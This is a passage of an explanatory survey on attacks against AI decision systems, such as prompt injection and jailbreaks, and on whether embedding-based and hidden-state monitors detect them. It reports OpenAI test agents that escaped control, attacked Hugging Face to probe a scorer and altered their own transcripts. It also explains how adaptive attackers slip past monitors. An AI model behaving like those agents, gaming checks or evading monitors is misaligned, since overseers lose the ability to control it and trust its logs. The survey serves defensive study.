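# Adversarial Manipulation of AI Decision Systems, and Whether Semantic and Geometric Monitors Can Detect It

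## The threat, and the terms needed to judge a monitor

An AI decision system is a program with a learned model whose output decides or triggers an action, such as moving an email to a spam folder or refusing a mortgage. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately steering such a system towards an output that its operator wants to prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current taxonomy of these attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and most of the names below come from it. It traces demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and an effective method against neural networks to 2013.

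Nobody can yet prove a modern learned model secure the way cryptographers can prove some ciphers secure. Engineers therefore adopt safeguards mostly because they seem to work in tests, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. This is one reason operators add a monitor, a separate check that reads a system's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm. A semantic monitor bases its alarms on the meaning of text, while a geometric monitor uses distances and directions among the numbers a model computes as it runs. To judge whether either kind detects manipulation, an evaluator must first specify the attacker, the target system and the method of attack.

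### Three decision systems

A credit score is the simplest example. A model takes in income, debts and payment history and returns a number, which a rule compares with a cut-off. A hiring score works similarly, except that much of the input is free text written by the applicant. Vassilev and colleagues class such systems as predictive AI, which in March 2025 still made up most industrial use of AI.

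A chat model that refuses some requests is also a decision system, though it shows no score. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, then on example answers and human preferences between answers to curb harmful output. The trained model writes a refusal as it writes any other answer, so there is no cut-off to inspect. An outsider who wants to know how close a refused request came to being answered has to look inside the model or try variations of the request.

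In an agent, a program prompts a model repeatedly. The model's output selects a tool and supplies its inputs, the program runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. If the tool is a web browser, every page it opens adds text written by strangers to the prompt. Each decision is a tool call, such as opening a page, sending a message or deleting a file, and a single task can contain many of them.

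### Four routes of manipulation

An attacker can craft the input to an AI system, which NIST calls evasion when the system is predictive. The attacker changes a sample, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies it. For generative systems, NIST's corresponding term is a direct prompting attack, which comes from the system's own user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output.

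An attacker can manipulate a model without access to the conversation by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the model later reads. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. They attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so that the model can treat data as instructions. The user is often the victim. NIST calls the attack agent hijacking when the planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions that its user did not intend. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats web pages as an untrusted source of input for any model that browses.

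In a multi-turn attack, the user sends a series of messages that each look harmless, adjusting them to the model's replies until it complies with something it would have refused at the start. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as a direct prompting attack. It deserves separate treatment in monitor design because a check that scores each message alone may not flag any of them.

The remaining route needs no attacker. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it collects more reward. If the reward is higher when a monitor flags nothing, training favours bad behaviour that the monitor misses as much as it favours good behaviour. NIST's taxonomy has no class for this. Its nearest entry is poisoning, which requires an adversary to tamper with the training data or the model. NIST came closer in January 2026, when it asked the public for information on the security of agents. Its notice (Federal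 Register, 2026) separates adversarial attacks and deliberate backdoors from the risk of uncompromised models that show "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. In its announcement of the request, NIST described models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

### Cases outside the laboratory

Some of the best-documented cases of evasion are frauds against identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, whose face recognition several US state workforce agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits they were not due. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get false driving licences past the same service as part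 of a 2.5 million dollar fraud. None of these methods required any knowledge of machine learning. The 80,000 figure includes only the attempts that ID.me noticed, so the number it missed is unknown.

The evidence on planted content is newer. In a 2026 study, Google searched for injections on public websites using Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Analysts looked for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search rankings, helpful guidance for AI systems, and some malicious attacks. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the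 Web*. Most of the malicious injections looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques in recent research papers.

These findings are mildly reassuring but limited. The search looked for known patterns, so it could miss new ones. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, which Google has reserved for a separate study. The 32 per cent rise is also relative, so it doesn't show how many pages are involved. The safest reading is that attempts are increasing and that most of them were crude in early 2026.

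One case involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own account on 26 August. The evidence on motive comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

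The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less, or not at all, to steal answer keys. The agents had assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any success reached in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so hundreds of agents spent days working against a monitor that partly did not exist.

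They also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. METR found alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. This may be the most useful number in the account for anyone who builds a monitor, because a monitor that reads logs relies on those logs being accurate.

METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR states that nothing important was removed without a note in the text. The agents METR investigated were being evaluated, not trained, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. The case is still good evidence that agents may work against a scorer, but it provides little evidence about what taught them to do so.

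### Writing a threat statement

The claim that a monitor detects jailbreaks can be tested only once the builder states who gains from an attack, what they can change, how often they may try, and what they know about the monitor. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides terms for each of these.

An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, manipulate its output, extract private information, or obtain something the system's owner has forbidden. A monitor that is good at detecting attacks with one of these goals may be useless against others.

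The limits of an attack depend on what the attacker can change. A chat user controls the prompt (NIST's term is query access). Someone who plants text on a web page has resource control. They can change what the model will read, but they never see the conversation. Control over the training data or the model itself gives an attacker much more power and requires different defences.

An attacker who sees only a classifier's verdicts can still search for an attack by changing the input slightly and watching for the verdict to flip. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting queries helps, but it doesn't stop an attacker from training their own substitute model, finding an attack that works on it, and using that attack on the real target.

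An attacker may know nothing about the system, see only the monitor's verdicts, or know everything. NIST divides attacks into black-box, gray-box and white-box, but its black-box category covers both attackers with no information and attackers who can query the system freely. For the reason just given, it is better to separate these two cases when judging a monitor. It also helps to consider what the attacker knows about the monitor separately from what they know about the model. If a company runs a freely downloadable model behind a secret monitor, an attacker may know all of the model's weights but nothing about the monitor.

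In a hypothetical but ordinary hiring system, a language model reads each job application and scores it from 0 to 100, and a recruiter sees only the top tenth. A monitor examines the same applications and the model's internal state, and sends suspicious applications to a person.

- Who gains: an applicant whom the model would otherwise have ranked too low. A paid application-writing service gains as well, and it gains again with every client.
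- What they can change: the text, layout and hidden parts of the applicant's own documents, and any web page that those documents link to if the system follows links. They cannot change the job description, the operator's instructions, the model or anyone else's application. A human reader must still find the result plausible, because success ends in an interview.
- How often they may try: once per vacancy for an honest account. A service with 500 clients can try hundreds of times a month, and more if many employers buy the same screening product.
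- What they know of the monitor: a single applicant knows next to nothing, since a rejection arrives weeks later and does not reveal whether the score or the monitor caused it. The service can compare outcomes across its clients and so obtains something like verdicts, with a good deal of noise. A former employee of the vendor may know everything.

Filling in the form separates cases that are all called "attacks". A hidden instruction in an application is an indirect prompt injection, because the recruiter is the system's user and the applicant is a third party supplying a document. An application with no hidden instruction, only wording tuned until the score rises, is closer to evasion, and a monitor that looks for instructions will miss it. The service is also a far more serious opponent than the applicant, though both submit the same kind of file, so tests designed with only the applicant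 in mind will be too weak.

The same four questions apply to a training reward. Nobody in particular gains, but whatever behaviour earns more reward becomes more common. Training can change the model itself, including the internal numbers that a geometric monitor reads, and it can do so at every step. If the monitor's output forms part of the reward, its verdicts feed directly into training. The screening vendor therefore needs a second statement, covering training, when it decides to retrain its model on, for example, the applications that passed without an alarm.

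### What a monitor can read

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, taking into account the tokens that came earlier. After the last layer, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

We can picture a language model's computation as a grid, with one column for each token of the text and one row for each layer, from the first layer at the bottom to the last at the top. "I managed a small team" might make five columns, so a model with 32 layers would have a grid of 160 cells. Each cell holds a hidden state, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers that the model has computed at that layer for that token. Engineers also call these numbers activations. Each new token the model writes adds a column on the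 right.

An embedding here is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. A model is trained to produce these lists so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. "I managed five people" and "I led a small team" would have nearby embeddings although they share almost no words, while the embedding of "I led a horse to water" would be far from both.

A semantic monitor usually works outside the grid of hidden states, comparing the embedding of a text with the embeddings of other texts. A probe, which is a common form of geometric monitor, is a small classifier trained on hidden states. It typically reads one or a few cells of the grid. A trajectory monitor follows a path, such as up one column through the layers or along one row as the text gets longer. It can also follow a sequence of messages or of an agent's actions outside the grid. Which monitors a company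 can use depends on its access to the model. A company that rents a model over the internet normally receives the text but not the hidden states.

### Hits, false alarms and the area under the curve

Most monitors give every case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe a monitor's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags.

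Suppose that 2,000 people apply for jobs and 40 of them have manipulated their documents. If the monitor flags 36 of the 40, its TPR is 90 per cent. If it also flags 98 of the 1,960 honest applications, its FPR is 5 per cent. The recruiter's staff then have 134 alarms to look into, and only about one in four is real. The other 98 may well include a security researcher whose application mentions prompt injection because she studies it. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the workload and the number of people wrongly flagged do.

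Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

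Suppose a monitor gives two attacks scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless cases scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an attack with a harmless case, and the attack scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor catches both attacks and wrongly flags one of the three harmless cases. At 0.8, it flags no harmless cases but misses one of the two attacks.

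Papers often report AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. An operator has to choose one, and AUROC can hide how well a monitor performs at that threshold. Two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.90. With monitor A, nine attacks in ten score above every harmless case and the tenth scores below them all. With monitor B, every attack scores above nine tenths of the harmless cases and below the rest. If the operator can tolerate an FPR of 1 per cent, A will catch 90 per cent of attacks and B will catch none. Real monitors are rarely so extreme, but an AUROC alone does not rule out a monitor like B, so operators also need the TPR at an FPR they can tolerate.

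### Static and adaptive attacks

A monitor's FPR depends on the population of harmless cases it is tested on, and its TPR depends on the set of attacks. The TPR also depends heavily on whether those attacks are static or adaptive. A static attack is made without regard to the monitor, so last year's jailbreaks are static for any monitor built this year. An adaptive attack is made or adjusted to defeat the particular monitor.

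Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, where the attacker has full knowledge. But attackers who know less can also adapt to a monitor. The application-writing service in the example knows nothing about how the monitor was built, yet it can adapt by keeping whatever got its clients interviews. Attackers can even adapt because of a mistaken belief. In METR's account, agents worked to defeat a check that OpenAI had apparently never built.

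There is a case for giving static results some weight. If most attackers use simple methods, a test on simple attacks is informative about the real threat. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (pages that imitate a real site to steal passwords) that passed 4,600 samples it was unsure about to analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple edits such as cropping and blurring, and saw no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in research. The crude web injections reported by Google are further evidence that attackers use simple methods. The phishing sample is biased, though, because it would not include any attack good enough to get a confident pass from the detector.

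One argument against testing a monitor only on static attacks is that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks and soon fell to stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues want every new safeguard to face strong adaptive attacks before anyone relies on it. A builder also collects static attacks before the monitor goes into service, from people who had no monitor to get past. Once the monitor starts to prevent the application-writing service's clients from getting interviews, the service has a reason to change what it sends.

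## Monitors that compare the meaning of texts

The application-writing service in the hiring example can reword a document in an afternoon, and a monitor that looks for fixed phrases may miss the new version. This is the main reason to compare meanings instead of words.

Semantic monitors use embeddings in three main ways. Some measure how far a text has drifted from the assigned task or from normal operation, some measure how close it is to known attacks, and others use a classifier trained on embeddings of attacks and harmless texts. The first two methods usually use the same formula.

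### Cosine similarity and drift from the task

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, or the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

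Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an agent's task is to summarise each applicant's work history, and the embedding of that task is (1, 0). The agent plans to check the dates of a job against a reference, and the embedding of this step is (0.8, 0.6). Both embeddings have length 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Next, the agent plans to look for the applicant's holiday photographs. The embedding of this step is (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the task is 0.6. If the monitor raises an alarm below 0.7, it flags the search for photographs but not the check of dates.

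Suppose a sentence hidden in one application tells the agent to summarise this applicant's work history as the strongest of all. Nearly every word of the request relates to the task, so its embedding might be (0.96, 0.28), which scores 0.96. The honest check of dates scores only 0.8, so no threshold can flag the hostile request without also flagging the honest check. The score measures how closely a step relates to the task, but this request is hostile because it serves the applicant rather than the agent's user.

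This kind of drift check is better suited to attacks that take an agent off topic, such as an instruction to send applicants' addresses to a stranger. It is less suited to catching an applicant who wants a higher score, because that attack doesn't have to go off topic.

### A store of known attacks

To build an attack store, an engineer collects known attacks and saves their embeddings. The monitor compares each new text with every saved attack and raises an alarm if the highest similarity passes a threshold. Adding an attack requires saving one more embedding, but no training. Each alarm also shows the closest saved attack, which helps a reviewer assess it.

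The threshold needs regular recalibration as the store grows. Adding an attack can raise a harmless text's highest similarity to the stored attacks but never lower it, so with a fixed threshold the FPR can only stay the same or rise.

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), paraphrases and synonyms get past rule-based detectors, which look for known attack wording. Embeddings should handle rewording better, but this helps only against new versions of stored attacks. An attack based on a new idea may be no closer to the stored attacks than an ordinary cover letter is.

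Some evidence suggests that measuring distances between embeddings is nearly as accurate as training a classifier. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a classifier with a detector that measures distances to prototypes, which are representative points among the embeddings. The distance method was 0.30 percentage points less accurate on two public benchmarks, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and 1.76 points less accurate on a third, BeaverTailsQA. However, the researchers had first retrained the embedding model to move harmful and harmless texts apart, so the result does not show that distances between off-the-shelf embeddings would work as well.

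### Classifiers trained on embeddings

A classifier can learn which of the numbers in an embedding matter, whereas cosine similarity treats them all alike. The builder labels a collection of attacks and harmless texts, embeds them all and trains a small classifier on the results. This training usually doesn't change the embedding model. Common choices of classifier are logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

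Ayub and Majumdar (2024) ran an early test in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. They gathered 467,057 distinct prompts from six public collections and embedded each prompt with three models. About 24 per cent of the prompts were malicious. They trained classifiers on a random 80 per cent of the prompts and tested them on the rest. A random forest on OpenAI embeddings performed best, with an AUROC of 0.764, while logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 0.637.

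Before duplicates were removed, about 97 per cent of the prompts came from a single collection. The test therefore mostly measured whether a classifier could recognise more prompts from that collection.

The AUROC is safer to use than the precision and recall that Ayub and Majumdar report (both about 0.87), which look better but are hard to interpret. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are real, and if a detector guesses, only about 24 per cent of its alarms on this data should be real. Yet one rival detector in their comparison has a precision of 0.762 with an AUROC of 0.500, which is equivalent to guessing. That precision is much closer to the share of harmless prompts (about 76 per cent), which suggests that the calculation treated harmless prompts as the class to be found.

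In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could catch types of attack that were missing from its training data. They sorted jailbreaks by strategy, such as playing a character or appealing to ethics. For each of five types, they trained the detector without that type and then tested it on that type. The detector was BERT, a small language model that they retrained in full for the task, and it caught between 92 and 100 per cent of the missing type. The lowest figure was for ethical appeals, which were the least similar to the other types.

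This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The missing types came from the same source collections as the training data. Three of the five types belonged to one family, so whenever one of them was removed, two related types stayed in training. Another classifier, with an accuracy of just over 80 per cent, had assigned many of the type labels, so some mislabelled examples of a "missing" type may also have stayed in training.

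The figures are also weak evidence about frozen embeddings, because Hawkins and colleagues ran this test only with the retrained model. On known jailbreak types, they also trained a separate classifier on the output of an unchanged BERT. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.997 for the retrained model. Classifiers that used only weighted word counts, which ignore meaning, did better than the frozen features, at 0.95 to 0.99.

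Akinrele and Gowda (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained logistic regression on frozen embeddings of 694 prompts from three collections, then tested it on other prompts from those collections and on three sets from elsewhere. They also ran word counts and a fully retrained language model, RoBERTa, on the same prompts. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent.

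| Test set | Frozen embeddings | Word counts | Retrained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 0.93; 51% | 0.90; 28% | 0.98; 55% |
| New harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.83; 19% | 0.67; 11% | 0.87; 44% |
| New injections, harmless prompts with attack-like wording | 0.65; 1% | 0.92; 23% | 0.83; 11% |
| New injections from a standard benchmark | 0.80; 6% | 0.74; 4% | 0.84; 10% |

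The embedding classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 on the standard benchmark, but at one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts it caught only about 125 of 1,993 attacks. On the set with attack-like wording, it caught about 5 of 339. Retraining the whole language model helped, but RoBERTa also did much worse on the new sets.

Embeddings beat word counts on two of the three new sets, which gives some support to comparing meanings. The exception is odd, because embeddings are supposed to be good at telling apart similar words with different meanings. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that this set contains telltale wording, which would favour a word counter. If so, the 0.92 is due more to the benchmark than to the strength of word counts.

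The training set had only 694 prompts, and a larger one might have given better results. But Akinrele and Gowda read the TPRs off each test set's own ROC curve. An operator has to fix the threshold before seeing the attacks and could get worse results.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) offers an explanation for such drops. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same 18 collections, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole collection in turn. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection with 96.6 per cent accuracy. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector can classify prompts correctly by recognising their collection while learning little about attacks. Fomin's probes used hidden states, but the lesson about test design also applies to detectors that use text embeddings.

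A builder should therefore test a classifier on whole collections held out of training, including harmless ones, before claiming that it catches new attacks. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only word counts, on the same data, is an easy way to check whether the embeddings add anything.

### Drift in an agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose that financial institutions monitor this text for changes. They give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73 per cent of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons, which a check on the approval rate would not detect.

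Their monitor joins all the reasoning steps from one run into a single text and embeds it. Before the agent goes into service, the operator averages the embeddings from a set of validated runs to form a baseline. The riskiest agents need at least 500 such runs, and people must review at least 10 per cent of the reasoning texts. Once the agent is in service, the monitor averages the embeddings of the latest 100 runs and computes

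drift = 1 − cos(baseline average, recent average)

The drift is 0 if the two averages point the same way, but it is rarely exactly 0 because two samples of normal runs differ by chance. To measure this chance variation, Narayanan and Nagaraj draw two random samples from the validated runs, one as large as the baseline and one as large as the recent window, and calculate the drift between them. They repeat this 1,000 times and, for the riskiest agents, set the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of the results exceed. A person reviews the agent if its drift passes the threshold, and the system takes the agent offline if the drift passes 1.5 times the threshold.

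Matching the sample sizes matters because an average over 100 runs varies more than an average over 250. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by comparing two halves of the 500 validated runs, the monitor flagged about 90 per cent of the riskiest agents, although these agents had not changed.

This design detects a change in an agent's general behaviour, but it cannot reliably catch a single manipulated run. Suppose 99 runs have the embedding (1, 0) and one manipulated run has (0, 1). The average is (0.99, 0.01), and the drift is about 0.00005. The proposal's thresholds for the riskiest agents were around 0.02. Without random variation, it would take about 17 manipulated runs in 100 to reach that level. Random variation already accounts for much of the 0.02, so fewer would be enough in practice, but one bad decision would still barely change the average. Monitors that check each of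 an agent's actions are better suited to stopping a single bad decision.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the proposal only in a simulation, using synthetic vectors and no language model. Of the 17 simulated agents, the ten they left unchanged stayed below the threshold. The seven whose vectors they shifted all exceeded it, with drift between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. Because they introduced the shift themselves and made it large, the result confirms that the calculation works but is no evidence that a manipulated agent's reasoning would move in the same way.

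They also say that the signal is only a proxy for the model's reasoning. A model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so a stable embedding does not show that the hidden reasoning is correct or unchanged. They add that an attacker who knows the baseline could change an agent's behaviour while keeping the drift below the threshold. If the provider releases a new version of the model, the old baseline no longer applies, and the operator has to suspend the agent and build a new baseline.

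### What an embedding leaves out

Text-only monitors take little computing power to run. Akinrele and Gowda could rerun their experiments on a laptop in about 40 minutes once the models and data were in place. None of these designs needs hidden states, though a monitor of stated reasoning does need the provider to release that reasoning. But these monitors depend on a heavily compressed version of the text. One of the models that Ayub and Majumdar used produces 384 numbers for every text, whatever its length.

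Negation is one of the differences these monitors are likely to miss. "Send the applicant's file to the agency" and "Do not send the applicant's file to the agency" share a subject and nearly all their words, so a model that places texts by subject may put them close together. How close depends on the model, so a builder can check by writing several dozen such pairs and comparing their similarity with that of ordinary paraphrases.

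A text may not show its writer's intent. A security researcher and an attacker can ask the same question about prompt injection in the same words, so an embedding of the question can't distinguish them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that classifiers raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks.

A monitor that embeds only the sentence containing an instruction cannot detect whether its source has the authority to give it. "Rank this applicant first" is legitimate when it comes from the recruiter but an attack when it comes from the applicant's own document. The embedding is the same in both cases, so no threshold or classifier applied to it can separate them.

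Akinrele and Gowda tried to fill this gap with hand-written rules that detect signs that a text claims authority it doesn't have. Combining the rules with RoBERTa raised the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent from 44 to 46 per cent on the new harmful requests and from 10 to 12 per cent on the standard injections. On the set with attack-like wording, it rose from 11 to 28 per cent, but the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. With rules like these, authority still has to be inferred from wording, but the operator of the hiring system knows which text came from the recruiter and which from an applicant, and can pass that to the monitor as a separate label.

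Long documents cause a different problem. If an embedding behaves roughly like an average of its parts, one planted sentence in a ten-page application will hardly change it. Splitting the document and checking each piece reduces this problem. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) does this without embeddings. It has language models read each piece and then combines their findings.

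Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, reports that the method caught between 92.5 and 98 per cent of 400 attacks, depending on the model, with an FPR of at most 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 without the procedure caught about 60 per cent. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, so the FPR on real users' requests could be different, and Shavit did not test against attackers who fully optimise against the detector. The procedure also took up to three times as long as using GPT-5.2 directly. An operator could reduce that time by using a faster monitor to select texts for the language model to examine, but the language model would then never see the attacks that the faster monitor missed.

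## Monitors that read the model's internal state at one point

An attacker can disguise a request, but the model still has to extract the request before answering. If a short story disguises a question about forging job references, the model can give useful advice only if some part of its computation represents the forgery. A monitor that reads hidden states may therefore detect the request even when the wording hides it.

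In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) looked for this effect in two chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. At each of 32 layers, they trained classifiers on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts that the model had refused, then tested them on harmful prompts it had not refused. Accuracy was above 80 per cent up to the twelfth layer and lower in the later ones. They attribute this to early layers identifying what a prompt asks for and late layers preparing the wording of the answer. The answer to a successful jailbreak opens like any other helpful answer, so the jailbreak prompt's late hidden states resemble those of a harmless prompt.

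In *HSF*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found instead that jailbreaks lay closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones in the last layer of Llama 2. Both groups relied partly on plots of a few dozen prompts per attack, and these two-dimensional plots discard most of the information in a hidden state. A builder should therefore test several layers instead of trusting either account.

Part of the signal may also come from the safety training that teaches models to refuse. Qian and colleagues compared 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones of similar length. The two groups separated clearly in three models that they class as aligned, but not in a fourth released without safety training. This evidence is weak because only one of the models lacked safety training.

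To read hidden states, a company must run the model itself or be its provider, as Google is for Gemini. A company that rents a model could instead pass each prompt through a second, freely downloadable model and read that model's hidden states. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) suggest this in *SALLIE* but do not test it. Those hidden states would show how the second model processes an attack, and the rented model may process it differently.

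Most of the monitors below read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because no earlier token's state can reflect the whole prompt. Some read several layers, but they add up or average the results and don't measure how the state changes from one layer to the next.

### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

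score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A further formula, the sigmoid, turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the bias is −2. A job application with a hidden instruction produces the hidden state (2, −1). Its score is 1.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) − 2 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. An honest application produces (1, 1), which scores 1.5 − 0.5 − 2 = −1, so p is about 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first application and passes the second, but at 0.9 it passes both.

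The training program starts with arbitrary values for the weights and the bias, then adjusts them repeatedly so that p rises for labelled attacks and falls for labelled harmless prompts. The trained probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. In the example, the boundary at a threshold of 0.5 is the line 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ = 2.

HSF, a detector built by Qian and colleagues, applies this formula to the last layer. It joins the hidden states of up to eight of the last tokens into one long list. Qian and colleagues trained it on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests, and for one poorly aligned model they added requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. With eight tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the probe has 32,768 weights, more than the number of training prompts, so it could fit chance features of those prompts. To reduce this risk, they use dropout, which randomly switches off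 part of the input during training. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the probe may learn to recognise the collection, a problem Fomin found. A probe trained on one model does not work on another, so each model needs its own.

PIShield is a simpler probe for prompt injections. Azov and colleagues describe it as applying logistic regression to the last token's hidden state at one layer, which the builder chooses because injections are easy to distinguish there.

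### Similarity to a refusal

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) needs much less labelled data. It monitors models that take both images and text by measuring how strongly their middle layers already point towards a refusal.

After the last layer, a language model converts the final hidden state into one score for each word or word piece in its vocabulary, and high-scoring tokens are likely to come next. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion to the hidden state at earlier layers. It then compares the result with a refusal vector, a list that has a 1 for each of about 20 tokens such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and a 0 for every other token. The score at layer l is

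Fₗ = cos(hₗU, r)

where hₗ is the last token's hidden state, U is the model's conversion table and r is the refusal vector. A high value means that the layer favours the words of a refusal.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six harmful and six harmless prompts and calculated the average difference in Fₗ between the two groups at each layer. They kept the range of layers where this difference was larger than at the last layer. In LLaVA, one of their three models, these were layers 16 to 29. The final score is the area under the curve of Fₗ over that range, which is close to the sum of Fₗ across those layers.

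The average AUROC over four test sets was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. Using only the chosen layers instead of all of them raised the AUROC on one set of image attacks from 0.64 to 0.83.

A jailbreak works by preventing a refusal, so HiddenDetect can catch it only if the tendency to refuse is still present in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues found that this signal was weaker and came later in jailbreaks than in direct harmful requests, and later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. They acknowledge that the method assumes unsafe prompts consistently produce distinct patterns, and that some attacks may not.

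### Distance to two averages

EEG-Defender compares a prompt with two prototypes at each layer. One is the average hidden state of harmless prompts, and the other is the average hidden state of harmful prompts that the model refused. The distance between a hidden state h and a prototype g is

d(h, g) = 1 − cos(h, g)

If the harmful prototype is closer, the layer counts as one vote that the prompt is an attack. Zhao and colleagues count the votes from the first three quarters of the layers (24 of 32 in their models). For Vicuna, the system refuses the prompt if it gets more than 12 votes.

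They tested the monitor on 750 jailbreak prompts made with ten methods. With it running, the share that got a real answer fell from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent on Vicuna and from 27.1 to 5.7 per cent on Llama 2. One attack method still succeeded 40 per cent of the time against Llama 2, down from 90 per cent. Both models also refused more harmless prompts. Vicuna answered 95.7 per cent of 300 harmless prompts without the monitor and 89.0 per cent with it, while Llama 2's share fell only from 94.3 to 92.3 per cent.

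Adding jailbreaks to the harmful examples may not help. When Zhao and colleagues stopped filtering out the harmful prompts that Vicuna had answered, attack success rose to 12.1 per cent and Vicuna answered only 84.7 per cent of harmless prompts. They suggest that the extra examples pulled the harmful average towards the harmless one; a single average represents a group poorly when its members lie in several different places.

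### A region with flat faces

A single flat boundary cannot always separate attacks from harmless prompts. Suppose one attack has the hidden state (2, −1), another has (−1, 2), and a harmless prompt has (0.5, 0.5). The harmless prompt lies halfway between the attacks, so a linear probe gives it the average of their scores. If both attacks score above the threshold, the harmless prompt does too. A monitor with two boundaries can separate them by treating a state as safe only if both numbers are at most 1.

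Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, generalise this into SaP, short for safety polytope. A polytope is a region bounded by flat faces. A prompt is inside the safe region if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every face k

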